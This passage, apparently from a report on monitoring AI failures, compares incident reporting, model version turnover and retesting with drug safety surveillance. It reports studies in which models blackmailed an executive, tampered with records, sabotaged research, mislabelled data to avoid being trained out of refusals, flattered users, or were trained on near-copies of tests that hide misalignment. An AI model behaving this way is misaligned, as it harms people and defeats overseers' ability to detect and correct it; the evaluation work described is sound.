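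| 1.5 times as high | 3.2 times as high | Unchanged | 4.8 times as high |
| 8 times as high | Half as high | 1.2 times as high | 4.8 times as high |

In the first row the models have not changed at all, and in the last they have become twice as reliable.

The first row is quite believable. OpenClaw and several more capable coding models came out during those five months. Someone who moves from a chatbot to an agent with access to her computer can lose files to it for the first time, even if the underlying model is the same. Agents also leave evidence that scores well, such as a screenshot of a destructive command. A rise in agent use could therefore increase credible incidents much faster than complaints in general. Publicity may have contributed too, since the attack on the matplotlib maintainer became news in the final month.

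Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that wider use or changes in reporting could explain the increase. They also say their method cannot supply the missing denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but did not. The increase is a good reason to look for that number, but it is poor evidence that models have become more inclined to scheme.

### What developers can count

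A drug company knows roughly how many packets it has sold, but not who takes the tablets or what happens to those people. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can record every session. It could therefore calculate how many agent sessions took place in October and in March, what share failed, and whether that share changed when a new version replaced an old one. Those figures would largely settle what caused the fivefold rise for that company's models.

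Outsiders have much less to work with. Dai and colleagues describe a study of ChatGPT's Reddit forum, where posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support increased substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but they could not tell how common such use was.

Some rates based on company data have appeared. OpenAI's estimate of possible psychosis or mania among its weekly users has the denominator that public complaints lack, but it counts users in a given state rather than failures by the model. The OpenAI study that replayed old conversations with new models comes closer to a failure rate, because it also measured misbehaviour in real use, but it left out coding agents, the products most likely to delete a customer's files.

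Counting failures is hard even with the logs. Suppose a developer has 10 million conversations and the model fails in 100 of them, or one in 100,000. An automatic classifier finds all 100 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, which is about 10,000 conversations. If the developer published the share of flagged conversations as the failure rate, it would be about 100 times too high.

The developer can correct the count by having people read a random sample of the flagged conversations. If five of 500 are real failures, the developer can estimate that about 1% of the 10,100 flagged conversations are too, which gives the correct total of about 100. The Wilson interval for five in 500 puts the total between roughly 40 and 230. A real classifier would also miss some failures, so the developer should check a sample of unflagged conversations too, although very rare misses would be hard to find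 that way.

Logs can show that a chatbot advised someone to stop taking a medicine, but usually not whether the person did so or became ill. When people download a model's weights and run it on their own computers, the developer has no logs of that use.

User reports remain useful even to a developer with complete logs, because a classifier finds only what it was designed to find. Anthropic's Clio tool can reveal unexpected uses of Claude by grouping similar conversations. But Dai and colleagues argue that complaints add something different, since the user has already judged that something went wrong. It makes sense to learn from complaints what to look for, then search the logs to find out how often it happens.

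### Proposals and legal duties

Dai and colleagues propose a permanent system for doing this, called aggregated individual reporting. People affected by a particular AI system would report specific experiences, and an administrator would analyse the reports together. Certain patterns would lead to action, such as returning to the previous model version.

Dai and colleagues contrast two American systems to show why reports need to be analysed together. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank, which must respond, but the researchers know of no wider enforcement resulting from the complaints as a whole. Analysts search VAERS, the national system for reports of harm after vaccination, for reactions that appear unusually often. After doctors noticed myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, in people vaccinated against COVID-19, analysis of VAERS reports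 helped to show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

A developer that runs the reporting system can check reports against its logs and fix the model, but it can also ignore embarrassing results. An independent organisation can put public pressure on the developer but knows little beyond what people send in. The developer could help by giving it overall usage figures, without handing over private conversations.

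*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments require developers to report certain harms and let users report voluntarily. It suggests starting with a short, tightly defined list, because important reports can get lost when too much must be reported. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) reaches a similar conclusion and stresses incentives to report. Among the 11 reporting systems it compares, the American aviation scheme protects people who report safety problems from some penalties, while the AI Incident Database offers no formal protection.

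A short list makes sense for compulsory reports, since companies need to know what the law expects of them. Restricting voluntary reports in the same way would be a mistake, because it would exclude harms that few people would have thought to list, such as, before April 2025, an AI flattering users until they stop taking their medication.

Some reporting is already compulsory. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents, with deadlines of between two and 15 days, according to Shaffer Shane and colleagues. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition of such an incident includes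 some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, but excludes deception during evaluations designed to elicit it.

These laws cover a small number of severe events, so the reports will not show how often models fail in ordinary use. The deadlines also start when a company learns of an incident, which may be long after it happened. Anthropic's October 2026 account of unintended actions by its models included some that the company had been slow to detect.

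## Carrying a finding to the next model version

By the time a developer has noticed, investigated and reported a failure, many of its customers may be using a different model. Regulators can spend years on a drug because the same molecule will still be on sale when they finish. In one study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in 96% of test runs. Anthropic retired the model in June 2026, about a year after the study came out.

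### How long a version lasts

The table takes retirement dates from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and the equivalent page from OpenAI, and counts from the date in each version's name.

| Version | Date in its name | Retirement | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | November 2026 | 14 months |
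| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Due December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Due January 2027 | 21 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | August 2024 | Due January 2027 | 29 months |

New versions come out faster than old ones are retired. Anthropic gives an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which seems to be one year after release. If so, the company released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart.

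Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives six months for most models, three for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. Once a model is retired, outsiders usually cannot rerun a case, although OpenAI may sell some customers continued access. Anthropic accepts that retirement limits research. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* repeats the company's promise to preserve model weights, so Anthropic itself could still rerun a case from Opus 4.

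A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a report that mentions only "GPT-4o" could refer to any of several models. A company can also rewrite the system prompt at any time without changing the weights. The available settings can change between versions too. Anthropic's recent models reject requests that alter how random the sampling is, so an investigator who tested an older version at a particular setting may be unable to use that setting on its successor.

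### Rare failures run out of time

Suppose a rare failure produces one usable report every six months on average, and investigators want three reports before they treat it as a signal. At that rate, a drug on sale for ten years would produce about 20 reports, while a model version that lasts 13 months would produce about two, with a 37% chance of reaching three. If all the model's users moved to a successor after two months, that chance would fall to about 0.5%.

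Common failures are much less affected by version changes, because a popular chatbot has so many users that a widespread problem can become obvious within days. Slow harms are harder to trace. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day for two years may use ten versions, and if she becomes ill, no single version stands out as the cause. Investigators would have to treat all versions of the product as one exposure, much as epidemiologists did with cigarettes, which manufacturers also redesigned over the years.

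### Pooling evidence from several versions

One remedy is to combine reports from successive versions, but the combined rate may not be accurate for any of them. Suppose one version deletes files in 50 of a million sessions, and its successor deletes files in none of nine million. The combined rate is five per million, which is a tenth of the old version's rate and higher than the new version's rate of zero.

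A compromise is to count the older evidence at a discount. Statisticians who reuse data from an earlier trial sometimes multiply its results by a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

combined rate = (*w* × old failures + new failures) / (*w* × old runs + new runs)

If the old version failed in 60 of 100 runs and the new one in none of 20, the combined failure rate is 50% when the old runs get a weight of 1, 20% with a weight of 0.1 and zero with a weight of 0. Nobody knows the right weight for two versions of a language model.

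How well a finding carries over to the next model version probably differs between developers. *From 8B to Frontier* reports on a 2026 study that tested 22 models on the published blackmail scenario, with 100 runs per condition. The table shows the results from runs without added instructions. The figure for Opus 4 comes from the original study.

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
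| Anthropic | Opus 4: 96% | Opus 4.7: 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 91% | GPT-5.5: 0% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 99% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 95% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek Chat: 72% | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 99% |

The Google models belong to different product lines, so that row is a loose comparison. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues found a similar split in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, which tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful ideas. The latest GPT and Claude models almost never complied on extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request.

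A remedy may not carry over either. An added instruction not to jeopardise human safety cut the blackmail rate to 10% in DeepSeek V4 Flash, but with the same instruction the rate was still 73% in V3.2 and 64% in V4 Pro. A customer who saw the instruction work well in V4 Flash would have been wrong to rely on it in V4 Pro.

A warning about a model loses value faster than a warning about a medicine. Anthropic no longer offers Opus 4, so a warning about it no longer helps customers. The blackmail study was still useful because it led Anthropic to change how it trained later models. Warnings about models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, stay useful longer because people can keep running those models for as long as they like.

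### Training against a published case

Publishing an AI failure can change the next model, because the developer can train against the published case and articles about it can end up in the training data of later models. Publishing a drug's side effects can change what patients feel and report, but it does not change the drug molecule.

Kutasov and colleagues report that no Claude model has blackmailed anyone in the blackmail evaluation since Haiku 4.5, which came out in October 2025. This may not be a cure, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are the two released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the test.

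Kutasov and colleagues studied the effect of such training on the older Sonnet 4. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI resisted the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misconduct over three tests, which covered blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

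| Extra training for Sonnet 4 | Amount of text, in tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, with responses that resist | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with responses that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The researchers got the better-reasoned responses by adding instructions to the prompt, such as being open about uncertainty and respecting established rules. They deleted these instructions before training. Training on 10,000 examples of correct behaviour in almost the same situation achieved surprisingly little without the reasoning.

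Training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test score but did not improve results on a separate automated assessment that covers a wider range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment" while leaving most of the misalignment in place. Training on the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, did improve results on the wider assessment, even though those examples look little like the tests.

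Released models show the same difference. Sonnet 4.5 had a blackmail rate near zero and Opus 4.5 had a rate of zero, but Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often in situations unlike its training examples. Although the scores alone don't show it, the zero from Opus 4.5 is better evidence, because Anthropic did not train that model on near-copies of the test.

The effect of articles about the study is harder to judge. Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 finished pretraining before the study came out, so their pretraining text could not have included any. Later models may have been trained on such articles, and might recognise the scenario as a famous test and behave well for that reason. But if the blackmail came partly from stories about rogue AIs, as Kutasov and colleagues believe, a year of articles about blackmailing chatbots might have made it more likely.

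### Forty-eight clean runs

A small replication from June 2026 illustrates how hard it is to interpret a clean result. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) tested whether models behave better when a prompt asks them to reason in the form of a story, with named stakeholders and explicit doubts. The test used the published scenarios about blackmail and corporate espionage, with two Claude models, one GPT model and one Grok model. Each model ran each scenario three times with the new prompt and three times with an ordinary one, for 48 runs in all.

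No model took the harmful action in any run, so the prompt had nothing to improve. Cooper and Velásquez think the scenarios have been public for so long that these companies' training now makes their models refuse. They conclude that a real test would need harder, less public scenarios.

The result of none in 48 is weaker than it looks. Each model had only 12 runs, so the Wilson interval for any one of them extends to 24%. The blackmail runs with the new prompt also all ended before the model had finished its answer. The researchers counted these runs as harmless because the reasoning seemed to be leading to a refusal, which is plausible, but the unfinished runs can't confirm it.

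Their explanation may well be right for the companies they tested, but publicity alone cannot be enough, because the developer also has to act on the published findings. Google and DeepSeek could read the same study, yet Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro still blackmail in almost every run.

### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is evidence of a real improvement only if a model that still had the problem would probably have failed. Suppose we think it equally likely that a developer has fixed a failure broadly or has fixed only the published case. After a test, the odds change as follows:

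new odds of a broad fix = old odds × P(clean | broad fix) / P(clean | narrow fix)

A broadly fixed model will pass the published case, and a narrowly fixed one will pass it perhaps 90% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds of a broad fix by only 1/0.9, raising its chance from 50% to 53%. If the investigator writes ten new variants, and a narrowly fixed model has a 30% chance of failing each, it would pass all ten only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). Ten passes would then raise the chance of a broad fix from 50% to about 97%.

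This assumes the variants are independent. If they differ only in names and job titles, they may count as little more than one variant, and a developer that generates thousands of near-copies has probably covered them already. A better variant keeps the underlying conflict but changes the harmful act available to the agent, the industry, the tools and how the agent learns of the threat.

The scenarios in *From 8B to Frontier* do not pass this test. The study found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 took the harmful action in at most 1% of runs in each of three scenarios, which involved blackmail, leaking documents and letting an executive die. Low rates in all three are better evidence than a low rate of blackmail alone, since Qwen 2.5 7B never blackmailed anyone but leaked documents in 49% of runs. But all three scenarios come from the same published research, so a developer could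 have trained against them all.

Lynch and colleagues' 2026 scenarios were new when the researchers used them to test the models in the next table. The last column shows the share of calls in which a model mislabelled an ethical refusal after learning that the correct label would help train models to stop making such refusals.

| Model | Published blackmail scenario | Tampered with company records | Gave the wrong label |
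|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 8 of 20 runs | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 3 of 20 runs | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0 of 20 runs | 82% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 13 of 20 runs | 11% |

The table shows that a model with a perfect score on the famous blackmail test can fail often in a situation its developer has not seen. It does not prove that the blackmail fix was narrow, because these are different kinds of failure from blackmail and Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce them.

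If a new model version fails a published case, that is strong evidence that the problem remains, because the developer has had a chance to fix it. Passing the case is only weak evidence of a fix unless the model also passes new variants. Someone who publishes a case should therefore keep some variants back. Other researchers cannot check unpublished variants, however, so it makes sense to publish a few each time and write new ones to replace them.

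### Medicines that change under the same name

Some medicines change too, and regulators have learned not to assume that old evidence still applies. In 2007 GlaxoSmithKline moved production of Eltroxin, a levothyroxine tablet for people with an underactive thyroid, from Canada to Germany. According to *The Nocebo Effect*, the hormone was unchanged, but the inert ingredients gave the new tablet a different colour, size and taste. New Zealand, which had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in 18 months.

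In *Thyroxine*, Faasse, Cundy and Petrie (2010) describe a health scare fed by false rumours that thyroxine tablets came from India or contained monosodium glutamate. In *Public engagement and the role of the media in post-marketing drug safety*, Dew, Gardner and colleagues (2018) argue instead that the publicity corrected the usual under-reporting of adverse reactions.

The dates of the reports are consistent with both views. bpac, which publishes advice for New Zealand doctors, gives a total of 462 reports by early August 2008, of which 419 arrived after media coverage in mid-June. The other 43 arrived over about eight months before that, a rate already more than 100 times the old one, so the coverage cannot explain the whole increase. But patients could see that their tablets had changed, which may have been enough to cause a nocebo effect.

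In Scoop's *Media statement*, the regulator, Medsafe, said that close to 30 countries sold the same formulation and that those it had asked were not receiving more reports. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel*, however, describes hundreds of reports after similar changes in Denmark in 2006 and in New Zealand, and says the manufacturer failed to pass these reports on to the Israeli health ministry. When Israel's tablets changed in 2011, doctors saw patients with hormonal problems but did not connect the problems with the new formula because they did not know the tablets had changed. Chatbot users are in the same position when a company updates the chatbot without telling them.

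In 2017, France replaced the lactose in Levothyrox, its version of levothyroxine, with mannitol and citric acid. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects that year, or 42% of the national total for all medicines. In an analysis of two million patients, the French regulator, ANSM, compared those on the new formula with those who had taken the old one a year earlier. Its report, *Levothyrox et médicaments à base de lévothyroxine* (2019), found no evidence of an increase in serious health problems. Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Aucune toxicité propre à la nouvelle formule* mentions a 31% rise in thyroid tests, which might reflect worry or real changes in hormone levels.

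Some chemists still suspect that the tablet is at fault. *Advancing drug safety and mitigating health concerns* suggests that ingredients such as citric acid could change how much of the hormone the body absorbs. A study of deaths and hospital stays could miss milder effects of such a change.

A new system prompt is like a new tablet containing the same hormone, but new weights are more like a new hormone, so with new weights there is even less reason to assume that earlier results still hold.

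Manufacturers use living cells or organisms to make biological medicines, such as antibodies and many vaccines, and small changes in production can alter the product. Under European rules, reports of suspected reactions should therefore include the brand name and batch number, so assessors can trace a cluster of cases to one batch. A dated model name such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 serves much the same purpose, but people who use a chatbot through an app may never see it.

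Influenza vaccines are probably the best precedent because everyone expects them to change. Manufacturers update the strains for each season if necessary, and European regulators look for an early rise in known reactions such as fever. In April 2010 Australia suspended seasonal influenza vaccination of young children after one company's vaccine caused far more fevers and convulsions than its earlier versions had. Investigators later blamed the combination of new strains and the company's manufacturing process, which had given good results for years.

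### Withdrawing an update as a dechallenge

OpenAI's withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 resembles a dechallenge. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

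The rollback was better than any medical dechallenge in one respect, because OpenAI could restore exactly the model it had used before. But OpenAI had changed the system prompt the day before, so any improvement on Monday could have come from either the new prompt or the rollback. Users also knew about the rollback, which may have affected what they complained about. The same problem affects a claim by a member of France's Assemblée nationale that bringing back the old Levothyrox formula had reduced patients' problems, because those patients knew which tablet they were taking.

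OpenAI could separate the two steps by running the same conversations through the old and new weights, each with the old and new system prompts. Finding the cause within the update would be more expensive. The update combined several changes, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, and OpenAI's early view was that together they had made the model sycophantic. To test that, the company would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes.

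The update had also done well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy and released it. OpenAI has since said it will add one. Retesting every known failure would have missed this problem unless sycophancy was already on the list, so an investigator also needs to look at ordinary use.

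### What to retest, and when

OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both the old and new models before they switch. An investigator studying a known failure can run the original case and its variants on both versions, as long as both are still available.

| When | What to do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The developer announces a retirement date | Rerun the original case and the variants on the old version, and save full logs | Outsiders may have only 60 days left |
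| New weights arrive, even under the same name | Run the original case, unpublished variants and a neutral control on both versions | The failure may have gone, moved or become worse |
| Only the system prompt, tools or permissions change | Rerun the original case and the variants that depend on what changed | The same weights can behave very differently |
| The new version has been in wide use for a few days | Read complaints and a random sample of conversations | New failures will not be on the list |
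| Nobody has announced a change | Run a small fixed set of cases every week | The company may have updated the model silently |

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the change that matters. An investigator needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 10%, and about 760 runs of each for a fall from 3% to 1%.

Suppose the coding agent that deleted a database in 30 of 50 runs receives an update. The new version deletes nothing in 50 reruns of the published case, but deletes data in eight of 100 unpublished variants. The investigator should now quote the 60% rate only for the old version. Customers should still keep their backups out of the new agent's reach, because it deleted data in situations its developer had not seen.
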